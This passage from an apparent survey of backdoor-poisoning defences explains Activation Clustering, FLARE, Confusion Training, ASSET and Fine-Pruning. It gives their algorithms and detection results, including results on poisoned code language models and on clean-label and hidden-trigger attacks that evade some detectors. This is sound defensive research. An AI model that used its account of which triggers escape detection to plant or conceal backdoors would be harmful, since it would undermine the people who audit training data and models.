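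Finally, Le and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. In a setting chosen with the poisoning rate known, using 50 directions instead of ten cut the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammar-based one. The success rate for the fixed trigger stayed at 100%.

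## Activation Clustering: splitting each class in two

Spectral Signatures removes the same share of images from every class, whether or not the class contains poison. Before removing anything, Activation Clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same year, splits each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poisoned. Like Spectral Signatures, it suits a defender who trains the model, and it needs no trusted set.

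### The algorithm

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one long vector.
3. Group the vectors by class.
4. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers, using independent component analysis (ICA).
5. Within each class, sort the reduced vectors into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
6. Test whether either cluster consists of poisoned samples.

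Chen and colleagues use only the last hidden layer because adding earlier layers made detection worse on handwritten digits. Step 4 is there because near and far points become harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows, and each sample has thousands of activations.

ICA looks for axes along which the data's values are as independent as possible. It worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and using 6, 10 or 14 components made little difference. Chen and colleagues don't explain why ICA did better, but rescaling is a likely reason. The usual ICA algorithm, FastICA, starts from the same directions as PCA, rescales them to equal variance, and then rotates the axes. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, and k-means depends only on distances, so only the rescaling can affect the clusters. Rescaling stops a natural feature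 that varies widely, such as the thickness of people's handwriting, from dominating the split.

IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes Activation Clustering. It offers PCA, FastICA and t-SNE for dimensionality reduction, but only k-means for clustering.

### Why k-means always returns two clusters

K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. If $z_i$ is the reduced vector of sample $i$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the clusters with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, this process tries to minimise

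$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i \in C_j} \|z_i - \mu_j\|^2.$$

K-means splits a clean class as readily as a poisoned one, because two centres fit any varied set of points better than one. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) points out that when a class forms a single even cloud, k-means tends to divide it into halves of similar size.

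A rough calculation shows when the split will follow the poison instead. Suppose the clean samples are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and lies at a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average. Cutting the clean cloud in half lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre by about $0.64\sigma^2$. Separating the poison lowers it by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, the same quantity that the poison adds to the variance in the analysis of Spectral Signatures. The poison therefore determines the split when

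$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2 > 0.64\,\sigma^2.$$

The poison has to lie about 2.2 standard deviations away if it makes up 15% of the class, and about 8 away if it makes up 1%. Guo and colleagues also note that k-means works poorly on clusters of very unequal size, so the method does poorly when there is little poison.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, shows what can happen when a defender trusts the split too readily. The study applied activation clustering to models that write Python code from a description. On entirely clean training data, one combination of model and settings flagged about 61% of the samples and another about 55%, while a version with a different clustering algorithm flagged only 1%. The smaller of two clusters can't hold more than half the samples, so in the first two cases the flagged cluster must have been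 the larger one. (Improta also tested poisoned data, with poor results, but that poisoning used no trigger and so says little about backdoors.)

### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Chen and colleagues propose three ways to carry out step 6.

Exclusionary reclassification trains a new model without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. If they are genuine, the new model should mostly agree with their labels. If they are stop signs with stickers, a model that never learned the sticker should call them stop signs. Let $l$ be the number of samples that the new model assigns to their own label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The score is

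$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p},$$

and the cluster counts as poisoned if the score is below a threshold, 1 by default. The most common other class is then the likely source of the poison.

This test only works if the first split separates nearly all the poisoned samples from the clean ones. If enough poisoned samples end up in the cluster kept for training, the new model will learn the trigger from them and assign the removed samples to the target class, which makes them look genuine. This was rarely a problem in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because k-means put poisoned and clean samples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

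The relative size test doesn't require training another model. The defender estimates the largest percentage of a class that could be poisoned, then flags any cluster that makes up a smaller share of the class. There is no default threshold because it depends on what the defender thinks the attacker can do.

The third test uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of clusters fits the data. For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the other samples in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the samples in the other cluster. The sample's score is

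$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the class gets the average over all its samples. A value near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a value near 0 means that the boundary is fairly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Above it, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison, on the assumption that the attacker controls less than half of the class.

### The digit 4, poisoned and clean

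Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. One class was the digit 4 in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. To poison it, they inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some 3s and labelled them "4", so that the altered 3s made up 15% of the class.

K-means divided the poisoned class into clusters of 15% and 85%. A new model trained without the smaller, suspect cluster classified 92% of that cluster as 3s and almost none as 4s. The ExRe score was 0, which marks the cluster as poison and identifies the source class. A defender who allowed for up to 20% poison would also flag the cluster by its size. The silhouette score was 0.22, above the suggested range.

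In the clean version, k-means split the 4s 30/70. The new model classified 86% of the cluster it hadn't trained on as 4s, about 15 times as many as it assigned to the most common wrong digit. The silhouette score was 0.09. Both tests correctly mark the class as clean, as does the size test with a 20% limit. But a defender who allowed for 33% poison, a rate that Chen and colleagues used in other experiments, would discard nearly a third of the genuine 4s.

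The table gives the size and silhouette results for all ten classes. The "7+" class combines 7s, 8s and 9s. The last three rows come from LISA, a traffic-sign dataset, and from film reviews.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
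| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7+ | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

No silhouette threshold sorts all twenty cases correctly. The poisoned 2s score 0.10 and the poisoned warning signs 0.09, while three clean classes score 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 would miss those two poisoned classes and raise no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.10 would flag the three clean classes and still miss the warning signs, and raising it above 0.13 would miss the speed limit signs too. Chen and colleagues suggest using trusted data, if any exist, to learn what each class scores when clean. That would catch the poisoned 2s but not the poisoned warning signs, because the warning signs also score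 0.09 when clean.

Relative size separates poisoned from clean clusters by only one percentage point across the twenty cases. The largest poisoned cluster holds 29% of its class, and the smallest clean one holds 30%. Exclusionary reclassification separates them by a much wider margin, with a highest score of 0.13 for a poisoned cluster and a lowest score of 3.54 for a clean one. Several of the published scores don't match the percentages printed with them, but the percentages alone would put every cluster on the same side of the threshold of 1. Chen and colleagues recommend exclusionary reclassification and used it in their main experiments.

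### How well the clusters matched the poison

In the main MNIST experiment, images of each digit were stamped with the trigger and labeled as the next digit, so that 10% of each class was poisoned. Activation Clustering put 99.97% of samples in the right group, and no class fell below 99.89%. Results were nearly identical when 15% or 33% of each class was poisoned.

Clustering raw pixels with the same settings reached an accuracy of only 58.6%, while declaring every image clean would be right about 90% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged samples that are really poison, was 15.8% for pixels and 99.96% for activations. At 33% poisoning, however, when a third of the "4" class consists of 3s, raw pixels reached an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 score of 86.4%, so a defender hardly needs the network's activations to detect the poison.

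Chen and colleagues cut the signs out of LISA's video frames, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes. They then repeated the stop-sign attack with an imitation Post-it note. The clustering was perfect at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. They couldn't get a backdoor to work at 10% or below.

For text, they used a small network that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labelled them negative. At a 10% poisoning rate, clustering again found every poisoned review and flagged no clean ones.

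A defender may want to look at a cluster before deleting it. For image data, Chen and colleagues arrange the cluster's images in a mosaic or average them into one picture. For text, they use a topic model to pull out typical words. The larger cluster of "negative" reviews produced words such as "bad", "dull" and "enough". The smaller one, with 479 reviews, produced the trigger itself along with "good", "fun" and "funni" (a shortened form of "funny").

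### Classes made of several subgroups

If a class naturally contains different kinds of things, clustering might separate them by kind and leave the poison spread over both clusters. Chen and colleagues tested this with the merged 7+ class, which they poisoned first with 6s and then with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned the warning-sign class, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, with both stop signs and speed limits. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in every case.

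They suggest that this works because training requires the network to distinguish 6s from 7s, so it represents them differently, and poisoned 6s stay close to genuine ones. But the network doesn't have to distinguish 7s from 8s if both are labelled "7+". In the plot that showed poisoned digits close to clean ones of their source classes, the 7s, 8s and 9s were not nearly as well separated from each other.

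These subgroups are large, like the cats and dogs that Tran and colleagues merged into "pets", so the same doubt remains about small, distinctive ones. If all the signs for a rare hazard ended up in one cluster, exclusionary reclassification would train a new model without any of them, and that model might well misclassify them. Something similar may have happened with the clean 5s, where the new model recognised only 57% of the removed cluster. The 5s still passed as clean because the mistakes were spread over several digits instead of concentrated in one.

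### Repair by relabelling

After finding the poisoned samples, a defender can delete them and retrain the network from scratch. For a faster repair, Chen and colleagues propose relabeling the samples with their source class and continuing to train the existing network on them alone. The trigger now appears with correct labels, so the network should learn to ignore it.

On MNIST, this repair took 14 epochs (passes through the data being trained on), compared with 80 for training from scratch. The repair's epochs were also shorter because they covered only the relabelled samples. If a third of the data were poisoned, the repair would process about one-seventeenth as many images as training from scratch.

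A network trained at that 33% rate was tested on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Before the repair, its error rate for each digit was between 31.3% and 35.2%, with an average of 33.3%. Afterwards it was between 0% and 1.6%, with an average of 0.7%. The paper doesn't give a separate attack success rate, but an initial error of one third would be expected if a third of the test images had triggers and the network got nearly all of those wrong. If so, the repaired network would misclassify only about 2% of triggered images, even if they accounted for all its remaining mistakes.

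### Where the evidence is thin

The original experiments used small images, short reviews and simple networks, and poisoned at least 10% of the target class. Hayase and colleagues later built a CIFAR-10 backdoor with 62 images, a little over 1% of a class. K-means should have the most trouble at such low poisoning rates. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the method, since the attacker would have to make poisoned samples resemble the target class inside a network they don't control.

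Attackers have since found ways to reduce the separation. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested defences against several attacks, including one with "hidden triggers", where the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class. Under that attack, the main directions of variation in the activations showed no clear gap between poisoned and clean traffic signs, and the researchers warn that methods such as Activation Clustering might then fail. Better clustering might not have helped much, because even when they trained a classifier on labelled clean and poisoned activations from a backdoored traffic-sign network, it sorted only 68% to 77% of the samples correctly.

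In clean-label attacks, the poisoned samples already have the right label, so relabelling them wouldn't make sense. A model trained without them would probably classify most of them correctly, so exclusionary reclassification would wrongly treat the cluster as clean.

Guo and colleagues designed a replacement that addresses several of these weaknesses but requires a small trusted set. It uses DBSCAN, which finds dense regions without needing their number in advance, so a varied clean class can form five clusters without being flagged. (Chen and colleagues had tried DBSCAN and preferred k-means for speed and accuracy, though on heavily poisoned data.) For each cluster, the defender takes the average representation and subtracts the average of trusted samples from the same class. If the cluster contains a trigger, the difference should be mostly the trigger's effect. The defender adds this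 difference to the representations of trusted samples from other classes, and if the network then assigns a large share of them to the class under inspection, the cluster counts as poisoned. This test doesn't depend on wrong labels, so it can also detect clean-label poison.

### Combining clusters with spectral scores

Since clustering and spectral scores use the same activations, a defender can easily compute both. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, from September 2026, merges them into one score. It reduces the activations with PCA, runs k-means on each class, and sets a flag $f_i = 1$ for every sample in the smaller cluster, but only if that cluster holds at most 35% of the class. This size guard is a version of the relative size test. The combined score is

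$$g_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{s}_i + \tfrac{1}{2}f_i,$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the sample's spectral rank within its class, from 0 to 1.

The study used CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel white square. The table shows averages over five runs. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column is derived from the class sizes.

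| Dataset | Share of training set poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Poison found by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
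| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

In the first row, k-means found nearly all the poison even though it made up only 4% of a class. In the last row, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any run, although the attack success rate was 97.2%. Half of the target class was poisoned, so if k-means separated the two halves correctly, the smaller cluster was well over the 35% limit and the guard suppressed it. This is the study's explanation, but the clusters weren't inspected to confirm it. By the same arithmetic, the 5% attack was only just under the limit, and poisoning about 5.4% of CIFAR-10 would have exceeded it.

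Loosening the guard would cause more false alarms, and some already occurred. On clean CIFAR-10 data, three runs flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. The study doesn't explain why. These counts would be consistent with a single class of 5,000 images splitting about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other, much as the clean 4s did in 2018.

The combined score beats the spectral score in every row but the last, mostly because of the clustering. A flag adds half a point, so no unflagged sample can outrank a flagged one, and the spectral rank only orders samples within each group. The study doesn't show that the combination beats clustering alone.

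It also tried a stricter rule that flags a sample only if it is in the small cluster and in the top 10% of its class by spectral rank. In one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, clustering alone found all of them with no false alarms. The stricter rule found 145, the most it could flag in a class of 1,449 images.

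## FLARE, ASSET and Confusion Training: detection when the last layer shows no cluster

Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Activation Clustering each look for the trigger's effect in a single layer, usually at or near the end of the network, but sometimes that layer contains little trace of it. Qi and colleagues tested all three methods at poisoning rates close to the lowest at which each attack still worked. On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering found no poisoned samples in six of eleven attacks. SPECTRE found at least 77% of the poisoned samples in each of the eleven, but on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, it found none in four of the same attacks.

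Poisoned examples with correct-looking labels can be especially hard to find. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles the target class's own features. Altering 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gave the attack a 99.7% success rate, and none of the three detectors found any of the 25.

Triggers that vary from image to image may shift the latent representation in different directions, and those shifts may not add up to a dominant direction or a tight cluster. WaNet, for example, warps each picture slightly, which changes different pixels every time. The evidence on WaNet conflicts. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and the same type of network, Activation Clustering found 8% of the poisoned images in Pan and colleagues' test and 90% in Hou and colleagues' test. Details of the attack or the training that neither paper isolates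 must matter a great deal.

Poisoning designed against these detectors can also blur the two groups.

### Looking at more than one layer

Clean and poisoned samples that don't separate at the last layer might separate at an earlier one. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) reports that the difference between them tends to peak at one critical layer, which a defender can locate using only clean samples. The defender then compares a suspicious input's activations at that layer with those of a few clean samples.

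Another approach, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), follows an input through the whole network. According to *TED++* (2025), a clean input stays near its own class from layer to layer, while a triggered one starts near a harmless class and moves towards the target class in deeper layers. *TED-LaST* (2025), a successor to TED, weights some layers more heavily because a faint trigger effect can be missed when all layers count equally.

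These methods check individual inputs, while FLARE, by Hou and colleagues, is meant to clean a training set. Their plots suggested that no fixed layer would work. In the all-to-all patch attack described earlier, the gap faded in the deeper layers, and in an all-to-all version of WaNet, most layers showed no visible gap. FLARE therefore combines evidence from every hidden layer.

### How FLARE works

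FLARE needs the training data and white-box access to a model trained on it, but no trusted set.

1. Train a network on the suspect data and run every training image through it.
2. In each channel of each hidden layer, measure how unusual every activation is.
3. Keep the most unusual activation from each channel, and join these values across all layers into one long vector per image.
4. Compress the vectors with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and cluster the whole dataset at once.
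5. If the clean images break up into several clusters, drop the last hidden layer and repeat step 4. Continue until most of the data holds together.
6. Split the data into two clusters and remove the more stable one.

Step 2 uses statistics that the network already stores. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which record an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each channel. FLARE converts an activation $a$ into a height on the corresponding bell curve:

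$$\hat a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Unusually large and unusually small activations both give a value near zero, so the minimum over a channel catches either kind. These values are also more comparable than raw activations across channels with very different ranges.

The clustering in step 4 uses HDBSCAN, which starts with a loose definition of a cluster and gradually demands that points lie closer together. The required density is $\lambda$, the inverse of a distance between neighbouring points. As $\lambda$ rises, clusters split into smaller ones, which gives a tree. A cluster's stability is the range of densities over which it survives:

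$$\kappa = \lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}$$

Hou and colleagues expect poisoned images to have higher stability because they share the trigger's features and stay packed together. Clean images vary more and soon split up.

Step 5 drops layers from the end because the last layers separate classes so well that cats and trucks can form their own tight clusters, and FLARE might flag one of them as the poison. It stops when the larger cluster, or one of its main descendants up to three levels down the tree, has a stability above 0.02. In one test, this step cut the share of clean images wrongly flagged from 20.15% to zero.

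FLARE clusters images from all classes together, whereas Activation Clustering first sorts them by label. An all-to-all attack spreads poisoned images over every class, but they can still form one group because they all contain the same kind of trigger.

### FLARE against 22 attacks

Hou and colleagues tested eight all-to-one attacks, seven all-to-all attacks and seven untargeted attacks, in which each poisoned image gets a random label. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 for each attack. The table averages their results by type of attack. The first figure is the true positive rate, the share of poisoned images found. The figure in brackets is the false positive rate, the share of clean images wrongly flagged. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and flags the image if the model's prediction stays the same. IBD-PSC runs a similar test by scaling the model's weights.

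| Type of attack | Activation Clustering | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 73.6% (1.7%) | 89.4% (22.0%) | 100.0% (6.0%) | 87.3% (2.8%) | 99.8% (0.0%) |
| All-to-all | 0.0% (10.0%) | 20.1% (23.1%) | 16.9% (3.1%) | 9.3% (4.9%) | 99.3% (0.0%) |
| Untargeted | 0.2% (9.9%) | 9.2% (22.6%) | 7.3% (5.7%) | 3.5% (5.7%) | 96.6% (0.0%) |

FLARE did worst on the untargeted version of WaNet, where it found 80.5% of the poisoned images. In the other 21 attacks it found at least 95.8%, and it never flagged more than 0.27% of clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, it found at least 93.7% of the poisoned images in all ten attacks.

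One of the all-to-one tests looks unrealistic. It was a clean-label attack that poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, exactly the size of one class, so the attacker would have had to alter every image of the target class. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 84.2%, against 94.2% for a model trained on clean data, which is about what you would expect if the model had never seen one of the ten classes without a trigger. Activation Clustering and Confusion Training both found nothing, but Activation Clustering could hardly have succeeded, since the class contained no clean images to separate from the poison. FLARE found all the poison, but accuracy after retraining was only 84.6%, presumably because removing the poison left the class empty.

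FLARE always flags one of the two clusters, even if the data is clean. It flagged 0.01% of images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 2.89% in unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet. Raising the stability threshold from 0.02 to 0.04 made no difference for four of the five attacks tested, but for the fifth, FLARE wrongly flagged 33.9% of the clean images.

In most cases, deleting the flagged images and retraining brought the attack success rate down to about that of a model trained on clean data, though that rate isn't always low. For one untargeted attack, which blends a pattern into the whole image, the retrained model misclassified 63.6% of the triggered images, while a model trained on clean data misclassified 69.6%.

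A quicker repair starts from the backdoored model. In each pass through the data, the defender trains the model to get the flagged images' labels wrong, then trains it normally on the rest. Across the 15 all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, this lowered the attack success rate to at most 6.6% and reduced clean accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Finding the poisoned images took Hou and colleagues three minutes, on top of about 23 minutes to train the network.

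### Confusion Training: making the ordinary task unlearnable

FLARE searches more thoroughly for traces of poisoning in a network that has already been trained. Qi and colleagues point out that a defender who controls training can instead train the detection model in whatever way best exposes the poisoned samples, because that model doesn't have to be accurate.

Confusion Training starts with an ordinary model trained on the suspect data. It then continues training on two kinds of batch at once. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels, and the other comes from a trusted set with labels that are deliberately wrong. If $(X, Y)$ is the suspect batch, $X'$ the trusted images and $Y^*$ their wrong labels, the objective is to minimise

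$$\frac{\ell(f(X), Y) + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell(f(X'), Y^*)}{\lambda}$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output $f$ misses a label, and $\lambda$ is a chosen weight, unrelated to the density in FLARE. It is greater than 2, so the wrong labels count for more than the suspect data.

In the example of the stop sign with a sticker, the trusted set contains ordinary stop signs, which Confusion Training labels "warning" in one batch and "speed limit" in another. This prevents the model from learning what a stop sign's shape and colour mean. But no trusted image has a sticker, so the model can still learn that a sticker means "speed limit". After training, the defender runs all the suspect data through the model and flags every image whose label the model still predicts.

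The wrong labels have to keep changing, because a large network could memorise a fixed set. It would then memorise the suspect data too, and every image would look poisoned. An image is also never given its true label, which pushes the model's accuracy on clean images below chance (10% for ten classes) and so reduces false alarms. The trusted images don't need to come with labels, because the initial ordinary model can label them.

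Qi and colleagues repeat the process several times. After each round they discard the suspect images that the model fits worst, which are mostly clean. Poisoned images make up a growing share of what remains, so the model learns the trigger more strongly in the next round. They also use a statistical test to identify the likely target classes, and flag images only in those classes.

With 2,000 trusted images, Confusion Training found at least 94% of the poison on average in every attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, including the attacks that had defeated SPECTRE. It flagged at most 3.5% of clean images, and attack success rates after retraining were below 4%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images, it found at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and flagged 0.1% of clean images. It worked about as well for malware recognition on a dataset of 600,000 computer programs.

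With a smaller trusted set, Confusion Training mainly loses more clean data to false positives. With 250 images, it still found at least 84% of the poison in every CIFAR-10 attack, but the false positive rate rose to as much as 21%. Accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%, so a defender with plenty of data might accept the loss. The choice of network is a bigger risk. The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, two other common designs. Qi and colleagues think those two are too hard to train under confusing conditions.

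### ASSET: pushing clean and suspect data apart

Pan and colleagues also train a special model for detection, but they give it opposite goals on the trusted set and the suspect data. ASSET stands for "active separation via offset". In its simplest form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b} L(f_\theta(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} L(f_\theta(x))$$

where $D_b$ is the trusted set, $D_s$ is the suspect data and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training alternates between a step that lowers $L$ on trusted images and one that raises it on suspect images. Clean images in the suspect data resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Nothing cancels the second step for poisoned images, and they end up with a high $L$.

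The quantity $L$ doesn't have to measure errors. A classifier gives each image one raw score per class, and ASSET uses the variance of those $k$ scores:

$$L_{\text{var}}(f(x)) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Lowering it makes the model give every class about the same score. This requires no labels, so ASSET can also clean unlabelled data. When the suspect data does have labels, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary classification error for the second term, because it separates the groups faster.

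This simple version works poorly when poison is rare. A batch may contain only one or two poisoned images, so raising the average $L$ mostly affects the clean ones. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it found 39% of the poisoned images and flagged 37% of the clean ones. It also works poorly on triggers that the network learns slowly, because the network has memorised the clean images by the time it learns the trigger.

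ASSET therefore picks out the most suspicious images in each batch. It feeds the outputs of a model trained normally on the suspect data to a very small network, which learns to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones. Clean suspect images look like trusted images, so they get intermediate outputs, while poisoned ones tend to get outputs close to 1. ASSET then trains the main model to raise $L$ only on the images with the most extreme outputs. In the same 5% test, this increased the detection rate from 39% to 99.5%.

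To set a cut-off, ASSET fits a bell curve to the lowest half of the $L$ values and flags any image whose $L$ would be extremely unlikely under that curve. Unlike Spectral Signatures, ASSET doesn't require the defender to guess the poisoning rate, but it does assume that at most half of the data is poisoned.

Pan and colleagues used 1,000 unlabelled trusted images and gave the same set to Confusion Training and SPECTRE. The table shows true positive rates on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates in brackets.

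| Attack and poisoning rate | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Activation Clustering | Confusion Training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 5% | 95.6% (2.9%) | 96.9% (0.3%) | 90.5% (40.1%) | 99.0% (3.7%) | 99.5% (0.6%) |
| WaNet, 10% | 0.6% (16.6%) | 1.0% (16.6%) | 8.3% (41.5%) | 95.8% (2.6%) | 90.7% (8.1%) |
| A different invisible trigger per image, 1% | 0.0% (1.5%) | 80.2% (0.7%) | 11.0% (41.1%) | 96.6% (4.4%) | 95.6% (0.4%) |
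| Narcissus, 0.05% | 0.0% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.1%) | 0.0% (34.3%) | 0.0% (5.5%) | 92.0% (0.3%) |
| Average of seven attacks | 51.9% (3.6%) | 68.2% (3.1%) | 48.9% (32.0%) | 83.5% (5.0%) | 95.8% (1.5%) |

Most of ASSET's lead over Confusion Training comes from the Narcissus attack, where ASSET found 23 of the 25 poisoned images and the attack success rate after retraining was 9.7%. The two methods are close on the other six attacks, and Confusion Training did better against WaNet.

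ASSET also handles heavy poisoning better than Confusion Training. When half of the training set contained a patch trigger, ASSET missed four of the 25,000 poisoned images and Confusion Training missed all of them. An attacker would rarely need that much poison, but with a blended trigger, Confusion Training already missed 3,659 of 10,000 poisoned images at a 20% rate. Pan and colleagues suspect that Confusion Training's settings suit only low rates. For CIFAR-10, ASSET took an hour in total and Confusion Training took an hour and three quarters, while ordinary training took half an hour.

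ASSET's largest advantage was in settings that the older methods weren't built for. One attack poisoned the unlabelled images used to pretrain a network. ASSET found 97.4% of the poison there, compared with 73.4% for the best of five older methods. Confusion Training needs labels, so it can't run on this attack. In four attacks on pretrained networks that a defender then fine-tunes, ASSET found an average of 97.2% of the poison, compared with 70.4% for SPECTRE and 63.8% for Confusion Training.

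Older methods do worse on fine-tuned networks, which Pan and colleagues attribute to greater overlap between clean and poisoned representations. Zhu, Wang and colleagues instead found poisoned samples more isolated in networks that started from pretrained weights. Both groups rely partly on two-dimensional plots, and they used different attacks and poisoning rates, so it isn't clear that pretraining by itself makes poisoned samples easier or harder to separate from clean ones.

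### What the methods assume instead

ASSET assumes that poisoned and clean images come from different distributions. Pan and colleagues support this with Le Cam's bound, a standard result in statistics. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, the lowest error any detector can achieve is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q))$, where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is 1 if the distributions never overlap. Clean data doesn't naturally contain the trigger, so in principle a perfect detector exists, but the bound doesn't guarantee that ASSET's training will find it.

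ASSET needs a trusted set that is clean and looks like the training data. The set can be small; ten images were enough to find 98% of the poison in a patch attack. But with one poisoned image among 1,000 trusted ones, the detection rate fell from 99.5% to 85.4%, and with ten poisoned images the method no longer worked. Trusted images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, worked almost as well as images from the original dataset. With traffic signs as the trusted set, ASSET found no poison and flagged every clean image.

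Confusion Training assumes that a model can still learn the trigger after losing the ordinary task. That seems to hold for most triggers, but not for Narcissus, whose trigger is closely tied to the target class's features. Confusion Training should also struggle with all-to-all attacks, because their triggers depend on the ordinary task, but the results are mixed. Qi and colleagues found 86.6% of the poison in one at a 1% poisoning rate, while Hou and colleagues found between 0.4% and 15.5% in seven all-to-all attacks at a 10% rate. Neither group tested the other's rate, so the difference could come from the amount of poison or from how they set up the method.

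FLARE still relies on the poison being separable from clean data, though in any combination of layers instead of the last one, and on the poison forming the tighter group. Every FLARE result above comes from its own paper. The lowest poisoning rate Hou and colleagues tested was 2%, or 1,000 images, which is 40 times as many as Narcissus used. At a 10% poisoning rate, FLARE detected 92.1% of the poison in an attack designed to reduce separation.

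Later papers by other researchers report mixed results for the two active methods. In *SCR* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, Confusion Training had the highest average detection rate of the existing methods on Tiny ImageNet, but it missed every poisoned image in one attack. *RPP* (2026) studies detection in datasets with unequal class sizes and tests both methods against ten attacks in several settings. In one setting, Confusion Training found 82% to 95% of the poison in nine attacks but only 22% in the tenth, Narcissus. ASSET found 92% of the Narcissus poison, which matches Pan and colleagues' figure, but only 53% in another clean-label attack, for which they had reported 97%. In another setting, Confusion Training found no poison in any of the ten attacks, and ASSET never found more than 15%.

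## Fine-Pruning: removing neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

The methods described so far sort training samples. A defender who has only the finished network must repair it directly, and *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed one of the first ways to do so. In its scenario, a user pays an outside company to train a network, and the company plants a backdoor. The company controls the whole training process, but the user keeps some clean inputs that the company never receives.

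Gu and colleagues had already found neurons that were active only when a sticker was present. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks for face and speech recognition. They reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy only if it has spare capacity, so the backdoor is probably in neurons that ordinary inputs don't activate. Removing those neurons should remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

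### The algorithm

1. Run the trusted inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Prune the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on the trusted inputs, and repeat step 2 until it has fallen by a set amount.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean data.

Here "neuron" means a whole channel of the convolutional layer. If $D$ is the trusted set and $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on input $x$, step 1 computes

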